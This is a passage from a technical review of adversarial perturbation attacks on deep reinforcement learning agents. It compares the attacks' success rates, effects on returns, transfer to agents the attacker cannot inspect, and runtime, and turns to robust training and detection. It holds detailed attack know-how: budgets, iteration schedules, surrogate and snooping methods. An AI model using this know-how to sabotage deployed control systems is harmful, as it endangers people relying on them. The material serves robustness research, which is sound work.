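The Nesterov attack lowered the quotient in every game, so it changed what the agent experienced. On BankHeist and Pong, it kept the sensitive pixels closer to those of ordinary play than the other attacks did, and Korkmaz notes the same resemblance in images of the patterns for these two games. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed the sensitive pixels least on Freeway, and DeepFool changed them least on RoadRunner.

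These results don't measure how strong the attack is. The attacked set contains the observations the agent sees while under attack, so the quotient falls both when a perturbation changes the network's gradients and when the agent plays differently and reaches other parts of the game. An attack that had no effect would score about the same as ordinary play, but a very damaging one could also score high if the agent's sensitive pixels stayed in the same place. The attacks also used different budgets. Korkmaz held the Nesterov attack to ε = 0.001, while the other three have different kinds of settings, such as a learning rate and a confidence margin. The Nesterov attack may resemble ordinary play more because its perturbation is small than because of its momentum or look-ahead.

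A simple experiment could isolate the effect of the look-ahead. An attacker would run the same rule twice on the same agent, measuring the gradient at $s_{adv}^t$ in one run and at $s_{adv}^t + \mu v_t$ in the other, and compare the returns. The budget, iterations and decay factor would stay fixed. With the settings in the 2024 paper and Huang and colleagues' scaling of the budget, the observations used for the two gradients would differ by about a thousandth of a grey level per pixel, so a difference in return would be surprising.

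## How much stronger does momentum make attacks on trained agents?

Against agents, momentum mainly helps targeted attacks. The most detailed experiments so far are in *ACADIA* (Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues, 2022), which tested four tasks. Momentum raised the share of steps at which the agent took the attacker's chosen action by up to 22 percentage points. Untargeted attacks already changed nearly every action without momentum, and adding it had little effect on the agent's return. Two studies from 2025 tested momentum on simulated robots, with conflicting results on whether it beats PGD.

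### How the ACADIA experiments worked

Ali and colleagues attacked DQN agents playing the games Pong, BankHeist and RoadRunner, and a PPO agent controlling Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. The attacker had white-box access and perturbed the observation at every environment step. It could change each number in the observation by at most 8/255. The step size was 2/255, and each iterated attack ran for 20 iterations. The master's thesis *ACADIA* (Ali, 2022), which has the same title as the paper, gives a decay factor of 0.99.

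With these settings, a pixel reaches its limit after four steps in the same direction, leaving many iterations in which it can reverse. After 20 iterations, the oldest gradient in the accumulator still has 83% of the weight of the newest.

They repeated the attacks on agents that other researchers had trained to resist perturbations. Some of these agents were trained with RADIAL, which adds a penalty to the training loss for decisions that a small perturbation could change. For Walker, they also attacked agents trained with ATLA, which trains the agent against a learned attacker.

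In the targeted attacks, the attacker drew a random target action at every step. An attack with no effect would still succeed whenever the target happened to be the action the agent was going to take anyway. Pong has 6 actions and the other two games have 18, so this would happen about 17% of the time in Pong and 6% in the others. Pong's six actions also amount to only three different moves, because up, down and no action each appear twice. Switching from one "up" to the other counts as a success but changes nothing in the game.

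Walker's actions are six continuous numbers between −3 and 3. An untargeted attack counted as successful if it changed them by more than 0.1 on average. This threshold is so low that every gradient-sign attack, including one-step FGSM, exceeded it at every step on the ordinary agent. Walker's success rates therefore can't show whether momentum helps.

### Three attacks built from the same parts

The three attacks that Ali and colleagues propose all begin with a random start. Each pixel moves up or down by 2/255, a quarter of the budget, before the first gradient:

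$$x_0 = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

- **iACADIA** then takes ordinary gradient-sign steps. It is almost the same as PGD, which instead starts each pixel at a random point anywhere within the budget.
- **miACADIA** adds the momentum accumulator, so it is MI-FGSM with a random start.
- **aiACADIA** replaces the accumulator and the sign with the Adam optimiser.

Adam's rule for this attack, leaving out the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

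$$m_k = 0.99\, m_{k-1} + 0.01\, \hat g_k, \qquad v_k = 0.999\, v_{k-1} + 0.001\, \hat g_k^2, \qquad x_k = x_{k-1} + \alpha\,\frac{m_k}{\sqrt{v_k}}$$

where $\hat g_k$ is the L1-normalised gradient. Both averages start at zero. Adam normally corrects for this, but the printed rule does not, so the first step is only 0.01/√0.001 = 0.32 times α. If the gradient stays the same, the steps grow to about 1.3α by the twentieth iteration, and a pixel needs seven steps to cover the budget instead of four. The attack therefore moves cautiously at first, while the early gradients are least reliable.

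Comparing miACADIA with iACADIA isolates momentum, because the two attacks share everything else. Comparing miACADIA with MI-FGSM isolates the random start.

### Momentum helps when the attacker wants a particular action

The table gives each attack's targeted success rate. "Robust" means trained with RADIAL. CW, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017, searches for the smallest perturbation, measured by Euclidean length, that produces the target action. It has no fixed perturbation budget and runs here for 1,000 steps.

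| Agent | FGSM | PGD | iACADIA | MI-FGSM | miACADIA | aiACADIA | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 35% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pong, robust | 16% | 72% | 73% | 65% | 78% | 75% | 16% |
| BankHeist | 66% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BankHeist, robust | 47% | 78% | 79% | 88% | 90% | 92% | 5% |
| RoadRunner | 43% | 76% | 76% | 96% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
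| RoadRunner, robust | 85% | 89% | 91% | 91% | 95% | 96% | 0% |

Momentum made no difference on the ordinary Pong and BankHeist agents, where iACADIA already succeeded every time. It raised the success rate from 76% to 98% on the ordinary RoadRunner agent and from 79% to 90% on the robust BankHeist agent. It added 5 percentage points on robust Pong and 4 on robust RoadRunner.

Ali and colleagues don't report the spread of these rates or the number of attempts behind each one. If each rate came from 100 attempts, sampling error could easily produce a gap of 10 points between two rates near 75%. The RoadRunner gain would still be convincing, the BankHeist gain would be borderline, and the two smallest gains could be chance. The rates may be more precise than this because an episode has many more than 100 steps, but neighbouring steps are not independent samples.

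Momentum matters more here than in untargeted attacks, which makes sense because a targeted attack needs a more precise perturbation. In RoadRunner, it has to raise one particular action above 17 others, including some the agent rates much higher. In iACADIA, pixels can jump back and forth by a quarter of the budget at each iteration, and momentum reduces this oscillation.

Smaller steps might also steady the attacks. Ali and colleagues used one step size for every attack, chosen after a sensitivity analysis across all of them, so iACADIA might close some of the gap with its own step size. On image classifiers, tuning the plain attack removed most of momentum's advantage.

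Ali also varied the number of iterations from 5 to 30 for targeted attacks on Pong. All three ACADIA attacks reached 100% success on the ordinary agent by 15 iterations, while most other attacks needed 20. Momentum can't be the reason, because iACADIA doesn't use it. On the robust agent, success rose with the number of iterations, and the two attacks with momentum or Adam succeeded clearly more often than the others.

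### Untargeted attacks and the random start

In untargeted attacks on the three games, iACADIA and miACADIA both changed at least 99% of actions on every agent, robust or not, so momentum had almost no room to improve the rate.

The random start did matter, but only on the robust Pong agent. MI-FGSM changed 75% of that agent's actions, and miACADIA changed 99%. PGD, which has a random start but no momentum, also reached 99%, so here the momentum attack was clearly weaker than the plain one. The results for this agent fall into a pattern:

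| | Starts at the clean observation | Starts at a random point |
|---|---|---|
| No momentum | I-FGSM: not tested | iACADIA 99%, PGD 99% |
| Momentum | MI-FGSM 75% | miACADIA 99% |

One-step FGSM, which also starts at the clean observation, changed 28% of actions. DI-FGSM changed 73%. It is an iterated attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, and it normally starts at the clean observation.

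Ali and colleagues attribute this to the loss not being smooth near the clean observation, so that a gradient measured there can mislead the attacker and a random step gets away from that area. Alternatively, the agent may give its chosen action such a high probability that the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes, and a small random change restores it. With a decay factor of 0.99, momentum would also make the effect of a bad first gradient slow to fade.

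Without a test of I-FGSM, we can't tell from these results whether momentum helped or hurt the attacks that started at the clean observation. MI-FGSM changed every action of the robust BankHeist and RoadRunner agents without a random start, so the weakness seems specific to this one agent.

Ali and colleagues report that their attacks gain "up to 22%" over PGD and "up to 24%" over MI-FGSM. The 22-point gain comes from momentum, in the targeted attack on ordinary RoadRunner. The 24-point gain comes from the random start, in the untargeted attack on robust Pong. These are the largest differences in the table, and most of the others are only a few points.

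### The returns were already at their floor

The next table shows the average return under untargeted attacks. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. According to Ali, the best agents score more than 1,200 on BankHeist and more than 4,200 on RoadRunner without an attack.

| Agent | FGSM | PGD | iACADIA | MI-FGSM | miACADIA | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21 | −21 | −21 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
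| Pong, robust | +20.7 | −20.9 | −20.9 | −20.5 | −20.9 | +20.85 |
| BankHeist | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist, robust | 0 | 2.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 252 |
| RoadRunner | 100 | 200 | 100 | 500 | 33 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, robust | 247 | 17 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 14,000 |
| Walker | 52 | 71 | 67 | 76 | 52 | −7 |
| Walker, ATLA | 351 | 330 | 325 | 331 | 322 | −14 |
| Walker, RADIAL | −49 | −49 | −50 | −49 | −50 | −14 |

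Every gradient-sign attack except FGSM on robust Pong reduced the return to almost nothing. The attacks used a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacks that Tekgul and colleagues tested had already reached the minimum return in nearly every Atari setting at 0.01, so at three times that budget a stronger attack can hardly lower the return further. Ali and colleagues say that their method also works with smaller budgets, but they show results only for 8/255, so their experiments can't show whether momentum lowers the return at smaller budgets.

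Including targeted attacks, the paper compares returns in 14 settings for RADIAL-trained and ordinary agents. The return was lower under miACADIA than under iACADIA in six settings, equal in five and higher in three. All the differences are small compared with an unattacked agent's score.

Some of these averages also seem to rest on very few episodes. Ali and colleagues say they ran every experiment 100 times, but for the ordinary RoadRunner agent they report a mean and standard deviation of 33 ± 47 under miACADIA and 100 ± 141 under iACADIA. Three episodes scoring 0, 0 and 100 would give the first result, and three scoring 0, 0 and 300 would give the second. Other entries for ordinary agents also fit three episodes, such as 20 ± 8 on BankHeist, which matches scores of 10, 20 and 30. If these averages do come from three episodes, a single episode could account for the whole difference between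 the two attacks on RoadRunner.

### What the Walker results can support

On the ordinary Walker agent, MI-FGSM left a return of 76 and one-step FGSM left 52, so 20 iterations with momentum did slightly less damage than a single step without it. Adding a random start to MI-FGSM also brought the return down to 52. These differences are small for a robot that can earn thousands. Ali and colleagues put the unattacked return of the ATLA agent at around 4,000, although an appendix to the thesis gives "more than 400" as the best return for Walker. The return tables don't include unattacked agents, so they can't resolve this discrepancy.

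The Walker results are hard to reconcile with earlier work. The Maximal Action Difference attack barely harmed a PPO agent on Walker2d at a budget of 0.05, but in this paper FGSM left the agent with a score of 52 at a smaller budget of 0.031. The agents differ, and the budgets may apply to observations scaled differently.

Ali and colleagues say they used cross-entropy loss throughout, but they don't explain how they adapted it to Walker's continuous actions.

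The RADIAL-trained agent did worse under attack than the ordinary one, with returns near −50. Its training should have had the opposite effect, and without its unattacked return, readers can't tell whether it could walk at all. The Walker results are therefore weak evidence on whether momentum strengthens attacks.

### Success rate and return can come apart

An attack can change few actions and ruin the score, or change nearly all of them and do moderate harm. These untargeted results from the same experiments show both:

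| Agent | Attack | Actions changed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, robust | FGSM | 47% | 0 |
| BankHeist | CW, 20 steps | 100% | 550 |
| RoadRunner | FGSM | 79% | 100 |
| RoadRunner | MI-FGSM | 99% | 500 |
| RoadRunner | CW, 120 steps | 83% | 11,700 |
| Pong, robust | FGSM | 28% | +20.7 |
| Pong, robust | MI-FGSM | 75% | −20.5 |

The most likely reason is that attacks differ in which wrong action they cause. CW looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, so it tends to switch the agent to its second choice, which is often nearly as good. FGSM uses the full budget in one step and can push the agent to a much worse action. The effect of wrong moves also depends on the game. Robbing a bank probably takes a long run of correct turns, so an agent that makes the wrong move half the time never succeeds. The robust Pong agent could tolerate 28% wrong moves, perhaps because it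 made many of them while the ball was far away or switched between two actions that do the same thing.

MI-FGSM changed more of the ordinary RoadRunner agent's actions than FGSM did, but the agent earned a higher return than it did under FGSM. An experimenter who reports only the success rate could therefore conclude that momentum made the attack stronger, even though it raised the agent's return.

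The targeted results have a related problem because the targets are random. When every attack succeeds, the agent plays at random, so its return can't fall below what random play earns. Higher targeted success would help an attacker more if they chose the most harmful targets, such as the action with the lowest Q-value. Ali and colleagues chose random targets to treat all the attacks equally, and they didn't test targets chosen for harm.

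### Carlini–Wagner against the gradient-sign attacks

CW with 1,000 steps matched the best attacks on ordinary agents, and it lowered Walker's return more than any other attack did, for both the ordinary agent and the ATLA-trained one. But against RADIAL-trained agents in the three games, it changed at most 3% of actions in untargeted attacks and did no better than chance in targeted ones.

Shortening the search to 100 steps reduced CW's success rate on targeted attacks to near chance, with rates of 17% in ordinary Pong, 5% in BankHeist and 7% in RoadRunner.

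The results are not quite directly comparable, because the gradient-sign attacks always use their full budget of 8/255, while CW trades off success against the size of the perturbation. The attacker chooses a constant that sets this trade-off, and if it is too low, CW produces a tiny perturbation that has no effect. Ali's table of settings lists only the number of steps for CW, not this constant. CW's failure against robust agents may therefore be due to the choice of constant as much as to the method.

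### What momentum costs in time

The table gives the average time per untargeted perturbation in milliseconds. Ali ran the Atari attacks on a cloud machine with two CPUs and the Walker attacks on a laptop-class processor.

| Task | FGSM | PGD | iACADIA | MI-FGSM | miACADIA | aiACADIA | CW, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 94 | 82 | 128 | 126 | 138 | 716 |
| BankHeist | 5 | 87 | 87 | 92 | 122 | 122 | 693 |
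| RoadRunner | 5 | 79 | 81 | 77 | 78 | 78 | 777 |
| Walker | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 174 |

The timings on image classifiers, where momentum added about 1%, are a better guide to its overhead than those on Pong, where it made an attack about a third slower than PGD. RoadRunner's observations are the same size as Pong's, yet momentum added no time there. For an image this small, the accumulator's extra arithmetic can't take the 2 milliseconds per iteration implied by the Pong timings. Ali and colleagues note that the times fluctuated a lot, and a shared cloud machine would explain that.

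The number of iterations matters far more than momentum. Ali and colleagues call their attacks realistic for time-sensitive use because each perturbation takes less than 140 ms. But on this hardware, 20 iterations don't fit into the 67 ms between an Atari agent's decisions, with or without momentum. At 4 to 6 ms per iteration, an attacker could run roughly 10 to 16. CW would take about ten times longer than the time between decisions.

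### Legged robots: PGD beats momentum

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked PPO agents that control two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. Each observation has 34 numbers, such as joint angles and body speed, and each action has 12. The budget ε was 0.025 for Aliengo and 0.1 for ANYmal. They ran 10 or 20 iterations with a step of ε/*N*, where *N* is the number of iterations, and averaged the reward per step over 20 episodes. A lower reward means a stronger attack.

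| Attack | Aliengo, 10 / 20 iterations | ANYmal, 10 / 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.941 | 1.141 |
| Random noise | 0.927 | 1.128 |
| FGSM | 0.819 | 0.947 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.787 / 0.789 | 0.875 / 0.878 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.791 / 0.795 | 0.870 / 0.876 |
| PGD | 0.734 / 0.701 | 0.805 / 0.804 |
| R+FGSM | 0.709 / 0.689 | 0.802 / 0.794 |

The two momentum attacks reduced reward more than one-step FGSM but less than PGD, on both Aliengo and ANYmal and at both iteration counts. With 20 iterations, MI-FGSM cut Aliengo's reward by 16% and PGD cut it by 26%. On ANYmal, the cuts were 23% and 30%. The percentages printed for ANYmal are larger because they were calculated relative to Aliengo's unattacked reward.

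These rewards were above their floor, so this experiment, unlike the Atari ones, could have shown momentum lowering the return. As in robust Pong, the three weakest gradient attacks were FGSM, MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM, which start from the clean observation. PGD and R+FGSM, which is FGSM with a small random step first, did better. Zhang, Duan and colleagues didn't test momentum with a random start, so we can't tell from the table whether the momentum attacks were weak because of momentum or because of their starting point.

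The Nesterov look-ahead made no visible difference. NI-FGSM and MI-FGSM differed by at most 0.006, while rewards varied by 0.02 to 0.06 between episodes. The L1-normalised look-ahead is negligible for images and small but not negligible for 34 inputs, where a single accumulated gradient shifts the average input by about 3% of a step.

### Navigation tasks: momentum usually beats PGD

*Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, reports a different result. The team used TRPO to train agents to steer a simulated racing car in three tasks: reaching a goal, driving in a circle and pressing buttons. They attacked the agents with a budget of 0.1, a step of 2/255, and 50 or 100 iterations. The table gives the average episode return over 1,000 episodes in three independent experiments.

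| Attack | Goal, 50 / 100 iterations | Circle, 50 / 100 | Button, 50 / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 42.1 | 9.1 |
| FGSM | 23.1 | 40.9 | 7.5 |
| PGD | 24.6 / 23.0 | 41.4 / 40.9 | 8.4 / 7.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 21.7 / 20.9 | 40.1 / 40.1 | 7.2 / 7.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 23.6 / 24.6 | 38.8 / 37.2 | 7.1 / 7.3 |
| TPGD | 20.3 / 20.7 | 33.9 / 33.8 | 6.5 / 7.0 |

MI-FGSM reduced the agents' return more than PGD did in five of the six comparisons, and more than FGSM did in all six. After Duan and colleagues trained the agents further against PGD, MI-FGSM was still stronger than PGD in four of six. NI-FGSM was stronger than MI-FGSM on Circle, weaker on Goal and about equal on Button. Against the retrained agents, NI-FGSM was weaker than MI-FGSM in five of six comparisons, so the Nesterov look-ahead gave no consistent advantage.

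The way this study implements PGD may explain part of momentum's success. At each iteration, the attack samples one action from the policy at the perturbed observation and another at the clean one, and its loss is the squared difference between them. If the policy is stochastic, the samples vary, which adds random noise to each gradient. Momentum would average out some of that noise. PGD's random start also had a scale of only 0.001 against a budget of 0.1, so the attack began almost at the clean observation and may have gained little from the random start.

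Neither explanation accounts for the legged robots. The two studies differ in too many ways, including the training algorithm, step size and number of iterations, to say which difference reversed the order. Running MI-FGSM with a proper random start and the same loss on both sets of agents would show whether momentum helps once the attacker has a good starting point.

TPGD, in the last row of the table, left a lower return than the momentum attack MI-FGSM in all six comparisons. It is PGD with a different loss, the KL divergence between the agent's clean and perturbed action distributions, which needs no sampled actions. On Circle with 50 iterations, adding momentum to PGD lowered the return from 41.4 to 40.1, while changing the loss lowered it to 33.9. Duan and colleagues also propose another loss, the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how much the two distributions overlap. With 50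 iterations, it lowered the return to 33.4 on Circle and 5.9 on Button. They didn't combine either loss with momentum.

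## Do the perturbations also work on agents the attacker cannot inspect?

The perturbations also work on agents the attacker cannot inspect, though they usually cause less damage. Whether momentum helps them transfer is much less clear. On image classifiers, nearly all of the measured gain from momentum is in transfer, but none of the main transfer studies on agents compares I-FGSM with MI-FGSM. One of them tested a momentum attack, but compared it only with single-step FGSM, and it did no better. The claim that momentum improves transfer between agents is therefore inferred from results on image classifiers.

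### Training a second agent on the same game

Huang and colleagues ran two black-box tests. In the easier one, the attacker knows the game, the training algorithm and the network architecture, but not the victim's random starting weights. It trains its own agent, the surrogate, and computes perturbations on that. In the harder one, the attacker doesn't know the training algorithm, so the surrogate and the victim are trained with different algorithms. They tested every pairing of the agents that had passed their selection threshold.

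Perturbations from a surrogate trained with the same algorithm did less damage than white-box ones, and those from a surrogate trained with a different algorithm did even less. Perturbations from a different algorithm still reduced the return substantially in most games, especially at larger budgets. Under the L1 limit, they were nearly as harmful as white-box ones for most combinations of game and algorithm. The L1 attack may transfer so well because it picks pixels that matter to any good agent, such as those around the ball in Pong.

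The harder test was less demanding than it sounds because all the agents had the same architecture. Every perturbation came from FGSM, so the experiment did not compare FGSM with momentum attacks.

More recent results show how much less effective FGSM can be when the attacker cannot inspect the agent. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents playing Breakout, with and without access to the victim's network. Their own attack, AAT, uses a transformer to generate each perturbation from the history of the episode. EDGE and S-T are designed to pick out the most important moments. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

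| Attack | DQN, white-box | DQN, from a surrogate | PPO, white-box | PPO, from a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 356 | 427 | 427 |
| FGSM | 34 | 118 | 41 | 130 |
| S-T | 58 | 68 | 44 | 69 |
| EDGE | 43 | 57 | 50 | 61 |
| AAT | 7 | 28 | 7 | 20 |

FGSM cut the DQN agent's return by 90% with access to the network and by 67% without it. He and colleagues attribute the weaker result to overfitting to the surrogate. By their own figures, S-T and EDGE declined much less than FGSM, though they list both among the attacks that declined most. S-T and EDGE use CW, a search over many steps, so an attack fitted closely to the surrogate doesn't always transfer badly. The comparison with FGSM is loose because the attacks also differ in when they strike. He and colleagues did not test MI-FGSM or NI-FGSM.

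### Copying the victim

An attacker who can't train in the victim's environment may still be able to copy the victim's behaviour. Xiao and colleagues trained surrogates to reproduce the victim's Q-values, which requires querying the victim. On TORCS, a driving simulator, FGSM perturbations from these copies did more damage than those from independently trained agents. This was true whether or not the copy had the victim's architecture.

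*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) describes a similar attack with copies learned from 1,000 to 5,000 demonstrations, again using FGSM. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), Vahid Behzadan and Arslan Munir trained two Q-networks with similar architectures on the same stored experience. They computed perturbations on one network with FGSM and with a method that changes only the most influential pixels, and more than 70% also affected the other network. The shared training data makes this an easy case of transfer, closer to transfer between image classifiers than between agents that learned separately. None of these experiments included momentum.

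### An attacker who can only watch

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2020), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who can alter the victim's observations but can neither play the game nor query the victim. The attacker eavesdrops on the signals passing between agent and environment and trains a proxy, a network that learns a related task. The choice of proxy depends on which signals are visible:

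| Setting | What the attacker sees | Proxy | What the proxy learns to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Observations | Psychic | The next frame |
| SR | Observations and rewards | Assessor | The discounted return that will follow |
| SA | Observations and actions | Imitator | The victim's action |
| SRA | All three | Any of these | As above, with better timing of the attack |

The victims were DQN and PPO agents playing Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. As an upper baseline, Inkawhich and colleagues also attacked from a surrogate agent trained in the same environment. Attacks from the imitator matched this baseline in all four games. The assessor generally needed a larger perturbation budget. The psychic was generally weaker but roughly equal to the others on Breakout, where the current frame fully determines the next.

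The assessor and psychic have no action labels to attack. Inkawhich and colleagues used the proxy's own output as the label and added a small constant, because otherwise the loss would be zero. If the constant is positive, raising the loss means lowering the assessor's predicted return. This may be another reason for the assessor's weakness, since a situation can look worse without changing which action looks best.

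Inkawhich and colleagues also found that small uniform noise alone badly hurt ordinary agents, though it had not badly hurt the Pong agent that Kos and Song tested. They therefore attacked only agents trained with noise, so that a drop in return would reflect transfer. Huang and colleagues did not plot a noise control for their transfer tests, so part of the damage at their larger budgets could have come from sensitivity to noise.

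In the SRA setting, the attacker can also choose when to attack. It predicts the next frame for every possible action, uses the assessor to estimate each frame's value, and perturbs the observation only when the values differ widely. This timing worked much better than attacking at random moments but less well than timing based on the surrogate agent.

### The one test of momentum

Inkawhich and colleagues computed perturbations with a one-step gradient attack and its momentum version, under both L∞ and L2 limits. They used the same five budgets for both and averaged the victim's return over ten episodes. They call the momentum attack's performance "unimpressive" compared with the one-step attack.

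They give two reasons. First, an iterated attack tailors its perturbation to the proxy, and a proxy that predicts frames or returns has a very different loss from the agent's. Second, even a surrogate with the same loss may have differently shaped decision boundaries, because each agent learns from its own experience.

On images, momentum is supposed to reduce a perturbation's overfitting to the model it was computed on, but in one broad comparison MI-FGSM was only a few points ahead of FGSM. A gain that small could easily be undetectable in agents whose returns vary from episode to episode.

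The result doesn't show that momentum is useless for transfer, because the test left out I-FGSM, which often transfers worse than FGSM on images. Momentum might have recovered much of the transfer lost by iterating without beating FGSM overall. The paper gives no decay factor, step size or number of iterations for the momentum attack, so readers can't tell whether it was well tuned. Its results are in plots, with no table of numbers.

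### One perturbation, other games

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, asked whether a single perturbation can work in other situations and even other games. The experiment had three steps:

1. Pick a random observation from one episode and compute the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action.
2. Rescale it to an L2 length at which random noise has almost no effect on the return.
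3. Add this same perturbation to every observation in another episode, either of the same game or of a different one.

Korkmaz measured the damage as

$$\text{Impact} = \frac{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\min}}$$

where the maximum is the agent's normal score and the minimum is its score when it always takes the worst action. An impact of 1 is therefore the greatest possible damage. The agents were Double DQN agents, and each figure averages ten episodes. The perturbations came from CW and from elastic-net, a variant that changes fewer pixels.

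| Game under attack | Random noise | Elastic-net, new for each observation | Elastic-net, fixed, same game | Elastic-net, fixed, another game | CW, fixed, another game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
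| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Only the last two columns measure transfer between networks, because in the same-game test the perturbation came from the agent under attack. Elastic-net perturbations from another game did far more harm than noise in every row. CW perturbations from another game did no more harm than noise on BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, so transfer depends on the attack method.

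In JamesBond, a fixed perturbation from another game did nine times as much damage as making a new perturbation for each observation. Korkmaz explains that the new perturbations caused a different wrong action each time, while the fixed one kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. In CrazyClimber, a similar push left the agent stuck in one place.

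Korkmaz then tested perturbations from ordinary agents on agents trained with a method from Zhang, Chen and colleagues that is meant to make them robust. Perturbations from the same game had an impact of 0.40 on RoadRunner, 1.00 on Pong and 0.76 on BankHeist. Those from a different game had impacts of 0.55, 0.66 and 0.24 respectively, while the impact of noise never exceeded 0.07. These agents therefore remained vulnerable to an attacker who had never seen their weights. But the study did not test a momentum attack, or a plain iterated attack as a baseline.

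### Why policies may not behave like classifiers

Unlike two ImageNet classifiers, which usually learn from the same pictures, two agents learn from the screens that their own play produces, so one Seaquest agent may spend its training near the surface and another near the sea floor. The attacker may therefore compute the surrogate's gradient on victim screens that are unlike most of the surrogate's training data. An imitator trains on the victim's own screens, which reduces this mismatch and may help explain why imitators did so well. But once an attack succeeds, the victim reaches situations that were rare in both networks' training.

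Momentum averages out differences between successive gradients on the surrogate. It can't remove an error that all those gradients share, so it may not help much when the surrogate is wrong about a whole region of the game.

Attacks can also fail to transfer when two actions have nearly equal Q-values. Suppose the surrogate's Q-values for up, stay and down are 4.9, 5.0 and 1.0, and the victim's are 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0. Both agents play well, but the attack starts from the surrogate's choice, stay, and pushes towards up. It succeeds on the surrogate but only strengthens the victim's existing preference for up. Dong and colleagues avoided such disagreements in image classification by using only images that every network classified correctly. An attacker can't do the same with an agent, because it has to perturb the observation before it sees the victim's choice.

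Switching the victim between actions with nearly equal Q-values also lowers its return very little. The sequential attack of Xiao and colleagues did more damage when they computed it from frames where the Q-values varied most than from frames where they varied least. A momentum attack could therefore change more actions than a plain one without lowering the return any further.

What happens after a wrong action matters too. Suppose an agent earns a reward only if it makes ten correct moves in a row, and a transferred attack spoils each move with probability *p*, independently of the others. The agent then earns the reward with probability $(1-p)^{10}$:

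| Moves spoiled by the attack | Chance of earning the reward |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 40% | 0.6% |

Doubling the success rate from 5% to 10% lowers the agent's return by 25 percentage points, but doubling it from 20% to 40% lowers it by only about 10. The same relative gain in transfer can therefore have a large or small effect on the return, depending on the budget. Real mistakes are also not independent, as the repeated action in JamesBond shows.

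### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would compute I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM perturbations on the same surrogate with the same ε, and score them by the return of held-out agents. These are agents that play no part in computing or tuning the attack. Duan and colleagues made a similar comparison, but only with access to the victim's network. The transfer version needs several further controls:

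- FGSM and random noise should run alongside the iterated attacks, to show whether iteration helps at all and whether the victims are merely fragile.
- Each attack needs its own best number of iterations, chosen on a separate set of agents, because I-FGSM transfers worse when it runs for too long.
- All three iterated attacks should start from the same point and use the same loss.
- NI-FGSM should divide by the mean absolute gradient, since the printed L1 version has almost no look-ahead on Atari images.
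- The budgets should include values low enough that the weakest attack doesn't already reduce the return to its minimum.

The experimenters should also record how often each attack changes the victims' actions on a fixed set of unattacked observations. This would separate the transfer of individual perturbations from what happens later in the episode. They should calculate uncertainty across agents as well as episodes, because ten episodes from one victim provide little evidence about how an attack would affect another.

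The attacks in the main test would take about nine hours per game on one graphics card. Three attacks, five budgets, eight held-out agents and ten episodes make 1,200 episodes per game. The estimate assumes 2,000 decisions per episode and ten iterations per decision, at the 1.3 milliseconds per iteration that Tekgul and colleagues measured for a Pong agent. Training the agents would take much longer, since Huang and colleagues needed up to two days for each.

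## How do robust training and detection hold up against momentum attacks?

Robust training can make the attacker's choice of method irrelevant, but only up to the perturbation budget used in training. Ali and colleagues attacked robust Atari agents with momentum methods using a budget eight times larger than that. Detection methods try to recognise perturbed observations without changing the agent. One detector caught about 98% of MI-FGSM perturbations and 96% of Nesterov ones, averaged over seven Atari games, with a 1% false alarm rate on clean observations.

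### Bounding the network's outputs

RADIAL, short for robust adversarial loss, comes from Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. It doesn't attack the agent during training. Instead, it computes a lower and an upper limit on the Q-value that each action could have under any allowed perturbation:

$$\underline{Q}(x,a,\varepsilon) \;\le\; Q(x+\eta,\,a) \;\le\; \overline{Q}(x,a,\varepsilon) \qquad \text{for every } \|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

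Interval bound propagation computes the limits by passing a range of values through the network one layer at a time. Each input starts as the range from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$. For a unit that computes a weighted sum, the centre of the output range is the weighted sum of the input centres. The radius is the sum of the input radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.

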